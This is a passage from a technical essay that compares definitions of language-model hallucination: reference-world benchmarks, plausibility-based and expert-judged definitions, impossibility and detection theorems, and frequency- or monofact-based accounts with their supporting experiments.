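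Programs compute the right answers for the gridworlds and for chess. For the terminal tasks, GPT-5.4 wrote the questions and rated how answerable and difficult they were, and the same process produced the reference answers. Fixed rules then score the replies, so the scoring is repeatable. Liu and colleagues' statement that no person or model annotated the answers in any of the three settings seems too strong for the terminal tasks. A mistake by GPT-5.4 in writing a question could become part of the standard of truth.

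The table shows hallucination rates for some of the models tested. The last two columns cover questions about uncertainty, where the right answer is often that the model cannot tell.

| Model | Gridworlds | Chess | Terminal | Uncertainty, gridworlds | Uncertainty, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with extended reasoning | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% | 0.1% | 23.1% |
| o3 | 6.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% | 0.3% | 23.1% |
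| Claude Opus 4.6, with extended reasoning | 6.4% | 24.7% | 15.7% | 3.4% | 39.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 44.5% | 56.5% | 1.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 62.9% | 38.4% | 0.5% | 47.1% |

The best models hardly ever misread what is directly in front of them in the gridworlds. GPT-5.5 got 0.4% of questions about what it could see wrong, but 25.3% of questions about cause and effect, such as which tiles a flood will cover. Extended reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on cause-and-effect questions from 20.1% to 25.2%, possibly because a longer chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to invent intermediate steps.

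In some tests, sources conflict. For example, a sign may contradict what the model can observe, and the policy is that the model's observations take priority. In one version of the chess test, the board shows the position correctly, but a line of standard notation describes it with two pieces swapped. Adding the incorrect line raised GPT-5.5's rate from 0.3% to 4.0%. A model that does not know which source takes priority can read both correctly and still give the wrong answer, so it is important to tell the model the policy, as Liu and colleagues recommend in their paper on the definition.

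According to the same paper, not every wrong answer is a hallucination. In the benchmark, however, the hallucination rate is the share of questions that a model got wrong. GPT-5.5 got 0.3% of the chess questions wrong with extended reasoning and 48.3% without it. Many of those errors are probably miscalculations, which most people would not call hallucinations. They still fit the formula, because a wrong answer implies something false about the game and the formula requires nothing more. But by that standard almost any wrong answer to a factual question is a hallucination, and the distinction between the two applies only to plans and actions.

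The questions about uncertainty depart from the formula differently. If the record does not show whether a file exists, the right answer is "cannot determine", so a model that guesses "yes" is marked wrong even if the file is there. The formula would not count that guess as a hallucination, because the claim is true in the reference world. To score such questions, the benchmark has to use the view function as part of the standard. This is sensible, since a lucky guess is poor evidence of reliability, but it defines hallucination differently from the formula.

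### Explicit choices and objective labels

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to make several choices. Open-domain questions do not come with a complete reference world, so a designer has to pick a limited one, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia on a certain date or a set of clinical guidelines. The rule for handling disagreements between sources may be subjective. Designers also decide how to divide an output into claims.

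Liu and colleagues say that a hedged statement such as "X is likely true" should not be treated as "X is true", and that it falls outside their framework unless the model gives a falsifiable statement, such as "X is 70% likely to be true". But a single outcome cannot falsify the 70% claim either. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain may still have been good even if the day stays dry. A program would need many such forecasts to test whether the percentages were right, but the definition labels outputs one at a time.

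Stating these choices makes the labels objective in a limited sense. Two laboratories that use the same chess position, rules and list of claims will get the same labels, whoever reads the output. A consumer price index is objective in a similar way. Critics can argue that statisticians chose the wrong basket of goods, but anyone who uses the same basket and the same prices will calculate the same index.

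For open-domain questions, the definition often falls short even of this, because nobody can list "the relevant facts from authoritative sources" the way statisticians can list every item in a basket. Until somebody replaces that phrase with data, a person or a language model has to decide which facts it covers while labelling, which is the problem the definition was meant to solve. Liu and colleagues recognise this, and say their framework shifts the goal from judging absolute truth to judging consistency with a specified reference.

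Consistency with a reference is easier to compute than truth, but designers can lower the hallucination rate by shrinking the reference instead of improving the model, because claims the reference does not settle are unknown and do not count as hallucinations. If a model invents a bookshop and the reference is a Wikipedia snapshot, the bookshop's existence is unknown unless the designer also declares that every real bookshop has a Wikipedia entry. Invented things are among the clearest examples of hallucination, yet a program can reject them only when it has a complete list of the real ones, as it does for medical codes.

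The definition can cover all the earlier ones because it leaves open the choices on which they differ. The Sherlock Holmes answer is a hallucination under one reference world but not under another. This helps readers compare benchmarks, because they can see the choices behind each one, but it gives a laboratory no reason to prefer either verdict.

### Plausible errors and expert judgement

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration use a definition that depends on the observer. Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations in medical devices*, define a hallucination as a plausible error. It is impactful if it makes the device perform worse at its task, and benign if it has no significant effect. An obvious error that users can trace to a known fault is not a hallucination. In symbols, an error $e$ is a hallucination for observer $o$ and task $k$ if

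$$\text{plausibility}_{o,k}(e) > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold.

They illustrate this with two CT scans, which are X-ray images of slices of the body. One has streaks because the scanner covered too few angles. Any radiologist can see that something went wrong, so the streaks are an ordinary artefact. In the other, an AI program that sharpens low-resolution images has added two loops of bowel and features that look like plaque. These additions look real, and a reader can identify them as false only by comparing the scan with one made from complete data.

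Requiring plausibility makes practical sense because doctors can allow for faults they recognise. A device that makes fewer harmful errors may still lead to worse outcomes if its errors are more convincing. Liu and colleagues' formula, however, treats the streaks and the extra bowel alike if both imply something false about the patient.

However, plausibility is difficult to code. Granstedt and colleagues say that the threshold probably depends on the observer and the task, and they leave it to others to run the studies needed to set it. The same error may fool a patient but not a doctor. One could set a threshold by showing each scan to 20 radiologists and calling an error plausible if fewer than five notice it, but the label would then depend on those radiologists as well as the scan. Impact is even harder to code because it can change after the program assigns a label. Granstedt and colleagues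 point out that a benign error in a patient's record may become impactful when somebody later relies on it to choose a treatment.

*Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) relies more directly on human judgement. It defines a hallucination as a statement that a model presents without qualifying language and that a competent human expert judges to be incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified. It recommends benchmarks that developers can run repeatedly in private, with public questions, code and scores, and that involve experts from the start.

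The researchers learned from their own study why it helps to involve experts early. They collected 64 questions about voting procedures and medical diagnoses. A political consultant and a doctor answered the questions in their own fields, and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered all of them. An automatic evaluator gave each answer 12 scores, including a total hallucination score. On the medical questions, the doctor's answers scored considerably worse than the model's. He had cited no sources (when pressed for one, he replied "med school") and had made more factual claims than the model.

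The total score is perfectly repeatable but apparently has little to do with truth. On the political questions, it nearly equals the score for density of factual claims minus the score for references to evidence. For the consultant, the difference is 10.71 − 1.54 = 9.17, and the reported total is 9.18. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the claims are true, so a confident expert will do badly, while a vague answer that mentions a few sources will do well.

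Norman and colleagues conclude that the metrics are a poor measure of how doctors communicate, but their own definition has a similar problem. They call a response unverified if it doesn't cite a source, so many of the doctors' answers would count as hallucinations if a model had written them. An expert might well overrule this, but then the standard is the expert's opinion, not the written definition.

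Their study also shows that experts can supply a reference more easily in some fields than in others. Arizona law determines who can register to vote there, so a program can check an answer against that law. Before test results arrive, a patient's joint pain could have any of several causes, and Norman and colleagues accept that the reference should reflect this uncertainty. If a doctor listed the possible causes, a program could check whether a diagnosis was on the list, but another doctor might have listed different ones.

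### Whether a model can avoid hallucination

The best-known result on what is possible in principle concerns avoiding hallucination. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a model as a computable function $h$ that maps one string of text to another. It assumes a ground-truth function $f$, where $f(s)$ is the only correct output for input $s$. A model hallucinates with respect to $f$ if, at every stage of training, $h(s) \neq f(s)$ for some input $s$.

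They prove that for any list of models that a program can generate, some computable $f$ makes every model on the list hallucinate. The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. A small invented example with three models and three yes-or-no questions shows the idea:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
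| Model A | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Model B | No | **No** | Yes |
| Model C | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Truth | No | Yes | No |

The last row reverses each answer on the diagonal, in bold. Model A is therefore wrong on question 1, model B on question 2 and model C on question 3. The full proof lists every model at every stage of training as $\hat h_0, \hat h_1, \dots$ and every possible input as $s_0, s_1, \dots$, and defines

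$$f(s_i) = \Delta(\hat h_i(s_i))$$

where $\Delta$ is a program that returns a string different from the one it receives. No model on the list can agree with $f$ everywhere. To produce infinitely many errors, Xu and colleagues choose $f(s_i)$ to differ from the outputs of all the models from $\hat h_0$ to $\hat h_i$. Model $\hat h_k$ is then wrong on $s_k$ and on every later input.

The proof is correct, but it concerns a truth function that somebody constructs from the models' own answers, so it does not show that the models must be wrong about facts such as capital cities. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale (2025)*, which repeats the argument, notes that it presumes a ground truth defined outside the set of models. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over to the real world because their formal world is part of it. That argument is not enough, because the theorem guarantees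 only that there is some $f$ that the models' answers fail to match, and people may never ask the questions where the mismatch occurs.

Xu and colleagues also give more natural examples, such as listing every string of $n$ letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are $2^n$ such strings, which is over a million when $n$ is 20. A model whose running time grows only as a fixed power of $n$ can't list them all once $n$ is large enough. That is a real limitation, but most people wouldn't call an incomplete list a hallucination.

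The definition is also very strict. It works like a character-by-character comparison with an answer key, so if $f(s)$ is "Canberra", then "It is Canberra" counts as a hallucination. Read literally, the definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, although Xu and colleagues say elsewhere that a model that never answers will never hallucinate. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends the argument to models that give probabilities and to questions with several right answers, so the result does not depend on one permitted wording. The theorem does not cover models that learn about $f$ in other ways, such as by searching a database, as many chatbots now do.

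Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but dispute its practical importance. They replace the single correct output with a set of acceptable outputs, $F_0(s)$, and consider how likely a hallucination is when inputs $S$ arrive with a certain probability distribution:

$$\text{hallucination probability} = P\bigl(h(S) \notin F_0(S)\bigr)$$

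They prove that, given enough good data, a training method exists that can with high probability bring this probability as close to zero as anyone likes. The method memorises the training examples and returns an empty string for any other input. Very long inputs are rare, and there are only finitely many inputs below any given length, so with enough data the program will have seen nearly all the short ones that people are likely to enter.

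This is consistent with the first theorem, because an infinite set can have a tiny probability. Suppose a machine picks the number 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Infinitely many numbers are greater than 20, but the probability that the machine picks one of them is only about one in a million.

Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucinations cause practical problems, the data or the algorithm is to blame, not the theorem about computability. This is a good answer to Cossio, who takes the theorem to mean that developers can never eliminate hallucinations and so must aim to manage them. But it offers developers little help, because the proof assumes that every training answer is acceptable and that the training questions follow the same distribution as the users' questions. It also needs an enormous amount of data, since even with only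 26 letters and a space, there are about $4 \times 10^{28}$ possible strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues show that in the worst case no algorithm can do much better without stronger assumptions about language.

The hallucination probability also gives every error the same weight. A medical chatbot with a very low hallucination probability could still be dangerous if its few errors concerned drug doses. Suzuki and colleagues accept that such a small probability may be negligible in some fields but not others.

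### Whether a program can detect hallucination

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a program, the detector, can tell if another model hallucinates. They represent each possible world as the set of statements that are true in it. The detector is given a list of possible worlds but is not told which one, $K$, is real. It receives statements from $K$ one at a time, and every statement in $K$ arrives eventually. It can also check whether the model would output a given statement. The model hallucinates if $G$, the set of everything it would output, contains a statement outside $K$. After each new statement, the detector guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

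They prove that a detector can succeed for every world on the list exactly when a program could work out which world is real from the same true statements. Computer scientists have studied this second task, called language identification, since the 1960s. To detect hallucinations, a program that has identified $K$ can search the possible statements for one that the model would output but that is not in $K$. To identify the real world using a detector, a program tests each candidate world as if it were a model's output. It discards any world that lacks a statement it has already seen, and any that the detector reports as hallucinating, because such a world contains statements that are not true. From some point on, the first remaining candidate on the list is always the right one.

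Karbasi and colleagues use numbers to illustrate the problem. Each world contains the multiples of one number, and the real world is the even numbers. A model that outputs multiples of 4 does not hallucinate, but one that outputs multiples of 3 does. They mistakenly state that no detector exists for this list of worlds. A detector can guess that the smallest number it has seen so far generates the real world. This guess will eventually be right, because the smallest number in each world generates it and the detector must see that number at some point.

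A different list of possible worlds makes detection impossible. Suppose all statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one possible world every statement is true, and in each of the others only the first $n$ are true, for some $n$. The model outputs every statement. An adversary shows the detector statement 1 over and over. The detector must eventually report a hallucination, because statement 1 may be the only true one. The adversary then reveals statement 2 and repeats the first two until the detector reports a hallucination again, and so on forever. Continued this way, the adversary shows every statement to be true, so the model never hallucinated, but the detector raises a false alarm infinitely often.

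Labelled false examples remove this difficulty. Here the detector eventually receives every possible statement, labelled true or false. It reports a hallucination whenever the model would output a statement labelled false so far, and not otherwise. If the model hallucinates, the detector will eventually receive one of the model's false statements, so it succeeds for every countable list of worlds.

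Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training with human feedback, and call explicit expert feedback "fundamentally necessary". Their theorem shows that such feedback is enough, but not that it is always needed, since the detector for the multiples works without it. They leave open whether other kinds of feedback would work.

Their detector would also be of limited use to a developer. It judges a model as a whole and does not label individual answers. Its guesses are right after some point, but it gives no signal when it reaches that point. It also requires a way to check whether the model would ever output a given statement, but a language model that samples from all its tokens gives nearly every string some probability. Such a model would count as hallucinating almost automatically, unless developers restricted its choices with a method such as top-k sampling. Finally,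 the proof assumes that every label is correct, although experts disagree about real outputs. Karbasi and colleagues leave noisy labels to future work.

### Why the theorems leave the definition open

All of these results take the standard of truth as given, as $f$ for Xu and colleagues, $F_0$ for Suzuki and colleagues, and $K$ for Karbasi and colleagues. Xu and colleagues explicitly set aside the problem of formalising correctness in the real world, and Suzuki and colleagues call their definition formal and not semantic. Xu's definition therefore gives Granstedt and colleagues, who build on it, a precise notation for an error, but they still have to find out what the correct scan would look like.

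Avoiding hallucination and detecting it are also separate problems. A model that always declines to answer avoids hallucination without any detector. In Xu and colleagues' proof, hallucination is unavoidable, but the function $f$ is computable, so a program that has $f$ can catch every hallucination by calculating $f(s)$ and comparing it with the model's output. For real questions, the hard part is obtaining $f$. The proofs don't require $f$ to be factually correct, and would still hold if it wrongly recorded Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature.

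## Definitions by frequency

A program can count things without deciding what is true, which makes frequency an attractive basis for a definition. It can count repetition in the output, such as a phrase that recurs within one sentence. Machine translation researchers were already counting repetition before ChatGPT appeared. A program can also count occurrences in the training data, such as the number of documents that give a person's date of birth. Researchers also count how often an answer recurs when a model answers the same question many times, but they use that count to measure the model's uncertainty.

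### Repetition in the output

*Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) tested two rules from earlier work. The repeated-phrase rule counts how often the most frequent four-word sequence in the translation occurs, does the same for the source, and flags the translation if its count is higher by at least two. Because the rule compares the two counts, a faithful translation of a song with a chorus will pass. The repeated-translation rule flags any translation that the system has produced for several different source sentences.

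Both rules are operational definitions. To test the labels, Guerreiro and colleagues trained a German-to-English system and collected 3,415 of its translations, most of which detection methods had flagged as suspicious. Professional translators found 294 hallucinations among them. Oscillatory hallucinations wrongly repeat words or phrases, fully detached ones have nothing to do with the source, and strongly detached ones keep a little of it.

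| Translators' label | Flagged by the repeated-phrase rule | Flagged by the repeated-translation rule | All translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 18 | 2,048 |
| Other translation error | 0 | 19 | 1,073 |
| Oscillatory hallucination | 32 | 2 | 86 |
| Strongly detached hallucination | 0 | 1 | 90 |
| Fully detached hallucination | 0 | 7 | 118 |

The repeated-phrase rule made no false flags, but it missed 54 of the 86 oscillatory hallucinations. One example in the paper is "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." The sequence "is the name of" occurs twice, only once more than any sequence in the German sentence, so a rule that requires a difference of two would not flag this translation. The repeated-translation rule did worse. Only 10 of the 47 translations it flagged were hallucinations, and 18 were correct translations, often of source sentences that meant much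 the same thing.

These rules are now mainly of historical interest, because current language models rarely produce nonsense of this kind, and a fluent sentence with a wrong date contains no repetition to detect. But Guerreiro and colleagues also looked at where the fully detached translations came from. For a German sentence about moving into a room and opening the windows, the system produced "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Of 44 distinct translations of this type, only four were exact copies of sentences in the training data, but the translations reused long stretches of text that were common there. The best-known theory about training frequency, by contrast, predicts false statements from how many facts are rare in the training data.

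### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Their example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. They make several simplifying assumptions:

- Each training document contains at most one such statement.
- The documents are independent draws from a fixed source, and everything in them is true.
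- There are far more false statements of this kind than true ones.
- Given the training data, all the statements that do not appear in it are equally likely to be true.

The argument begins with the facts that the training data lack. Let $p(U)$ be the probability that the next document from the same source would state a fact missing from the training data. A developer cannot count missing facts, but can estimate this probability with a method that goes back to Alan Turing and that I. J. Good published in 1953. Take one document out of a collection of $n$ and check whether its fact appears in any of the others. If it doesn't, the document would have brought something new. This happens exactly when the fact is a monofact, one that appears once in the whole collection. Repeating the check for every document gives the Good-Turing estimate:

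$$\widehat{MF} = \frac{\text{number of monofacts}}{n}$$

The estimate and $p(U)$ have nearly equal expected values. A fact with probability $p$ appears exactly once in $n$ documents with probability $np(1-p)^{n-1}$. Summing over all facts and dividing by $n$ gives the expected value of the estimate, $\sum p(1-p)^{n-1}$. The expected value of $p(U)$ is $\sum p(1-p)^{n}$, because a fact contributes only if it appears in none of the $n$ documents. Each term in the second sum is $1-p$ times the matching term in the first. This factor is nearly 1 for a rare fact, and for a common fact both terms are close to zero.

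A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala extend this to text by grouping all the statements to which a model assigns the same probability. The model is calibrated if the total probability it gives each group equals that group's total probability in the source. Training a model to predict text tends to make it better calibrated.

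A calibrated model therefore has to reserve about $p(U)$ of its probability for statements it has never seen. If it reserved less, it would underestimate how often new facts turn up. (A group that mixes seen and unseen statements complicates this, but the assumption that unseen statements are all alike keeps the effect small.) The model has no way to tell the unseen truths from the unseen falsehoods, and the falsehoods are far more numerous, so almost all of the reserved probability goes to them. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

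$$g(H) \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{Mis} - \frac{3q}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $g(H)$ is the probability that the model generates a false statement. $\text{Mis}$ is the model's miscalibration, which is 0 for a calibrated model and at most 1, and $q$ is an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to false ones. The last term allows for the chance that the training sample is unrepresentative.

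### An example with a million statements

Suppose the training data contain a million statements, and 200,000 of them are monofacts. The estimate $\widehat{MF}$ is then 0.2. Suppose also that the model is perfectly calibrated, that there are at least a million false statements for every true one, and that we want 99% confidence, so $\delta$ is 0.01. The bound is

$$g(H) \ge 0.2 - 0 - 0.0003 - 0.0062 = 0.1935$$

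At least 19% of the statements that the model generates will be false, even though it never saw a false statement in training.

The result depends heavily on the other terms. If miscalibration is 0.15, the guaranteed minimum drops to about 4%, and if it is 0.2, the bound guarantees nothing. A program that only repeated sentences from its training data would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated because it would give no probability to new facts. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the ratio $q$ is 1/364. At 99% confidence, the term $3q/\delta$ is then 0.82, which makes the bound useless for birthdays, even though they are highly arbitrary facts.

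Kalai and Vempala describe a nearly calibrated model whose hallucination rate is at most $\widehat{MF}$, so the bound can hardly be improved when the error terms are small. The model usually picks a statement from its training data, but with probability $\widehat{MF}$ it picks an unseen one at random.

The theorem does not explain invented citations, perhaps the best-known kind of hallucination, because few article titles are monofacts. The title of a real article usually appears in several places, such as its authors' web pages and publication indexes. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may not have enough capacity to store all the titles, which is plausible but does not depend on facts appearing only once.

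### Generating statements and recognising valid ones

In *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI presents a more general result by Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues. They compare generating text with an easier-looking task, answering the question "Is this valid?" Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. A test for the second task takes half of its examples from the true training source and half at random from $E$. Any language model can take this test if one counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If the model misclassifies a share $m$ of the examples, then the probability that it generates an error satisfies

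$$\text{err} \ge 2m - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - c$$

where $c$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the probability that the source gives to those same statements.

The test can fail in two ways, and the proof considers each separately. If an error passes as valid, the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, which is the probability of drawing it at random from $E$. The model therefore generates such errors at least as often as random draws would produce them. If valid statements fail, the model gives each a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so their total is at most $|V|/|E|$. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability on statements below this threshold as the source does, and the part that isn't on valid statements is on errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

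This result covers failures unrelated to rare facts. OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The word is in the question, so the model was not missing a fact. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, counts letters reliably.

For arbitrary facts, the paper derives a version of the earlier bound that allows for questions and for the answer "I don't know". A singleton is a question that the training data answer exactly once, not counting "I don't know". If singletons make up a share $sr$ of $N$ training examples, and every question has at least $w$ possible wrong answers, then with probability at least 99%

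$$\text{err} \ge sr - \frac{2}{w} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - c$$

This version works for birthdays, where $2/w$ is only 0.005, but the next term is large unless there is a great deal of data. With a million examples, 20% singletons and perfect calibration, the bound is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.118, or about 0.08. This is less than half the rate in OpenAI's summary of the result, which is that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, one expects base models to hallucinate on at least 20% of them. With a billion examples, the bound rises to 0.19.

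Base models have only learned to predict text. Further training can reduce both their hallucination and their calibration. OpenAI points out that a system with a database of answers and a calculator never has to hallucinate if it answers "I don't know" to everything else. However, the paper argues that common scoring rules discourage models from giving that answer.

### Innovation

In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) argue that innovation is the simplest property that makes hallucination unavoidable in Kalai and Vempala's framework. A model has this property if it gives any nonzero probability to statements outside the training data.

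One direction is easy. Everything in the training data is true by assumption, so a model that generates a falsehood has generated something new. In the other direction, suppose the source contains at most $K$ facts. All the statements in $U$, the set of unseen statements, are equally likely to be facts, so each one is a fact with probability at most $K/|U|$. If the model gives some probability to an unseen statement, that statement is therefore false with probability at least $1 - K/|U|$. Das and Srivastava also prove a bound on the rate. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

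$$g(H) \ge g(U)\left(1 - \frac{K}{\delta\,|U|}\right)$$

If there are at least a million unseen statements for every fact, then at 99% confidence at least 99.99% of the unseen statements the model generates are false. This holds for any amount of training data, so more data will not help a model that still generates unseen statements at the same rate.

This comes close to a frequency definition, and it would be convenient. Anyone who has the training data could generate a thousand outputs, search the data for each one and report the share that are missing, without knowing which are true. However, "unseen" and "false" are nearly equivalent here because of the framework's assumptions. Das and Srivastava say explicitly that a fact in this framework is just a statement that belongs to the source. If the source is Wikipedia, a true sentence that is missing from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination.

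Das and Srivastava's experiments do not really test the connection with truth. They trained small models on 2,350 customer reviews, using n-grams (sequences of n words) to predict each word from the few before it. They then compared the share of new outputs with the share that people and language models judged not to be reviews, and the two were close. But the judges assessed only whether a text was, or could be, a review, so a grammatical review praising a dish the restaurant has never served would pass. In another experiment, with 10,000 made-up biographical records, every new record was also false. They acknowledge that this might have been expected, since the records had so little structure.

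### Rare, unseen and false

Kalai and Vempala begin with a set of false statements, $H$, and predict $g(H)$, the probability that a model will give to that set. The number of monofacts helps to predict $g(H)$, but it can't be used to identify which statements belong to $H$. Similarly, an insurer can use the share of wooden houses in a town to predict how many houses will burn down, but not to determine whether a particular house is on fire.

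A frequency definition would do what the theorem does not, and decide the label from the count. In its simplest form, it would be

$$h(y) = 1 \text{ if } y \text{ occurs fewer than } k \text{ times in the training data, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

With $k = 2$, the definition would label all 200,000 monofacts in the worked example as hallucinations, even though they are all true by assumption. With $k = 1$, it flags only unseen statements, which avoids this problem but still gives the wrong label in two of the four cases below.

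| Output | In the training data? | True? | Label with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | Yes, often | Yes | Not hallucinated |
| An invented account of a stranger's lunch | No | No | Hallucinated |
| 17 < 124398 | No | Yes | Hallucinated |
| People use only 10% of their brains | Yes, often | No | Not hallucinated |

The inequality comes from Kalai and Vempala, who ask how it differs from an invented book title if nobody has written either down. They answer that people know they can make up true inequalities but not true book titles, so they exclude such systematic facts from their theorem. A frequency definition could exclude them too by exempting whatever follows from the training data, but a program would then have to decide what follows from what. Van Deemter analyzed summaries and restaurant descriptions and found that "follows from" is precise only for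 formulas.

The myth about brains is the opposite problem. It is false, but a model may well repeat it because so many people have written it down. OpenAI lists this among the causes of error as "garbage in, garbage out". The theorems do not cover such myths, because they assume that the training data contain no falsehoods. Real training data contain many, and the more popular a myth is, the less likely a frequency definition is to classify it as a hallucination. One could count only reputable sources, but somebody would have to choose them, and that choice would be the standard of truth. One could also accept that a popular myth is not a hallucination, as Bang and colleagues do when they define hallucination by consistency with the training data.

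Scientific discoveries raise the same difficulty as the inequality, since they cannot already be in the training data. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, show that Kalai and Vempala's assumptions leave almost no probability for discoveries, because every unseen statement looks equally unpromising. They replace this with a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible without settling. If each statement on the frontier has a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true, then

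$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \le \frac{\text{expected discoveries}}{\text{expected hallucinations on the frontier}} \le \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

For example, if every candidate has a 25% chance of being true, the model should make one discovery for every three hallucinations.

Uzunoglu and colleagues then trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, using training sets with different shares of monofacts. They counted a proposal as a discovery if it matched a result from after the models' knowledge cutoff. A higher share of monofacts, which predicts more hallucination, also led to more discoveries. A definition based on absence from the training data would label all these discoveries hallucinations, even though they were true.

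### Experiments with controlled training data

Even if frequency fails as a definition of hallucination, it could still be useful as a predictor. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this by building artificial worlds in which they knew every fact. In one, the facts were film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They drew training sets of 10,000 records, varied how often records were repeated, and trained simple models that choose each item based only on the one before it. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too, so hallucination could stay below the monofact rate without breaking the bound.

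Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four older language models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on invented biographies. In one test with the smallest, T5-Small, 27.65% of the training examples were monofacts. During the last third of training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. With the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, but early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%.

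Miao and Kearns describe this as raising miscalibration while keeping the monofact rate fixed. The rate is fixed in the original 10,000 examples, but a fact that the model sees ten times per pass is hardly a monofact. If one counts the repeated copies and assumes that the chosen examples were typical, the monofact rate in the last stage was only about 18%. The experiment is good evidence that repetition in training can change how often a model hallucinates, but weaker evidence about why, because the frequency of a fact depends on whether one counts the documents collected or the examples shown to the model.

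In these experiments, Miao and Kearns labeled a generated biography as hallucinated if it was missing from the full list of true ones, regardless of frequency. They had that list because they wrote it. A developer working with real data would have the frequency counts but no such list.

### Experiments with real questions

Most companies keep their training data secret, so few researchers can count how often a phrase appears in it. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) used RedPajama, a family of models with public training data. They indexed 1.3 trillion tokens of this data and counted how often sequences of one to five tokens from each question and answer appeared in it. They checked whether these counts predicted wrong answers on three collections of questions.

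The counts were weak predictors. For questions without an accompanying passage, the frequency of the question's wording gave an AUROC of about 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. The probability that the model assigned to its own answer was a better predictor on all three collections. Combining the counts with that probability raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1% on trivia questions and from 58.8% to 72.7% on NQ-Open, though the NQ-Open results varied widely between runs.

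Very frequent answers were often wrong. On some questions from NQ-Open, the model produced only "Q:", the marker that introduces a question in the prompt. A rule that flags rare text would miss this error. The study's labels are imperfect because the main results count any answer that does not exactly match a reference as hallucinated, but "Q:" is clearly a wrong answer to a question about the Tower of London.

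The study also shows that the results depend heavily on what is counted. Of the five-token sequences in the NQ-Open questions, 44.4% did not occur in the 1.3 trillion tokens. Many were ordinary, such as "asked king to send him", so a program that counts exact wording will treat much normal English as unseen. To count claims instead, it would have to recognise the same claim in different words, and its label would then depend on that judgement as well as on the count. Das and Srivastava tried an intermediate approach, treating an output as new only if its similarity to every training sentence, as computed by a language model, was below 0.95. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and a sentence with one wrong digit may be very similar to a true one.

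### Medical codes

Frequency was even worse at predicting errors in medical coding. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested how Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 assigned codes from SNOMED CT, a standard list of medical concepts, to phrases in a test set of 68 hospital discharge summaries. A code counted as hallucinated if it was not in the March 2025 US release. When the models could not look codes up, between 10.9% and 19.3% of the codes they gave were hallucinated.

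Born and colleagues measured how common each concept was by labeling 100,000 discharge summaries with a commercial program and counting the results. Rarer concepts had a slightly higher share of hallucinated codes. The correlation of −0.0386 was statistically significant, but squaring it shows that frequency accounted for only about 0.15% of the variation. The frequency of the phrase itself had no significant effect.

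This result does not refute Kalai and Vempala, because hospital notes are not the models' training data. A diagnosis that doctors write down every day may rarely appear online next to its numerical code. The correlation measure also assesses how well the data fit a straight line, so it could understate an effect confined to the rarest concepts. The result does show that a developer without the training data cannot expect to find the hallucinations just by counting words in a similar collection of documents.

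The definition Born and colleagues used to label the codes works much better than a frequency definition would. A program can check any code against the official release. Some of the hallucinated codes were deprecated, and others came from other countries' editions. Because these codes have been published, they may well occur in the training data, and a frequency definition could accept them. The official release doesn't include them because it lists only codes that are currently valid in the United States.

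### Errors from frequent patterns

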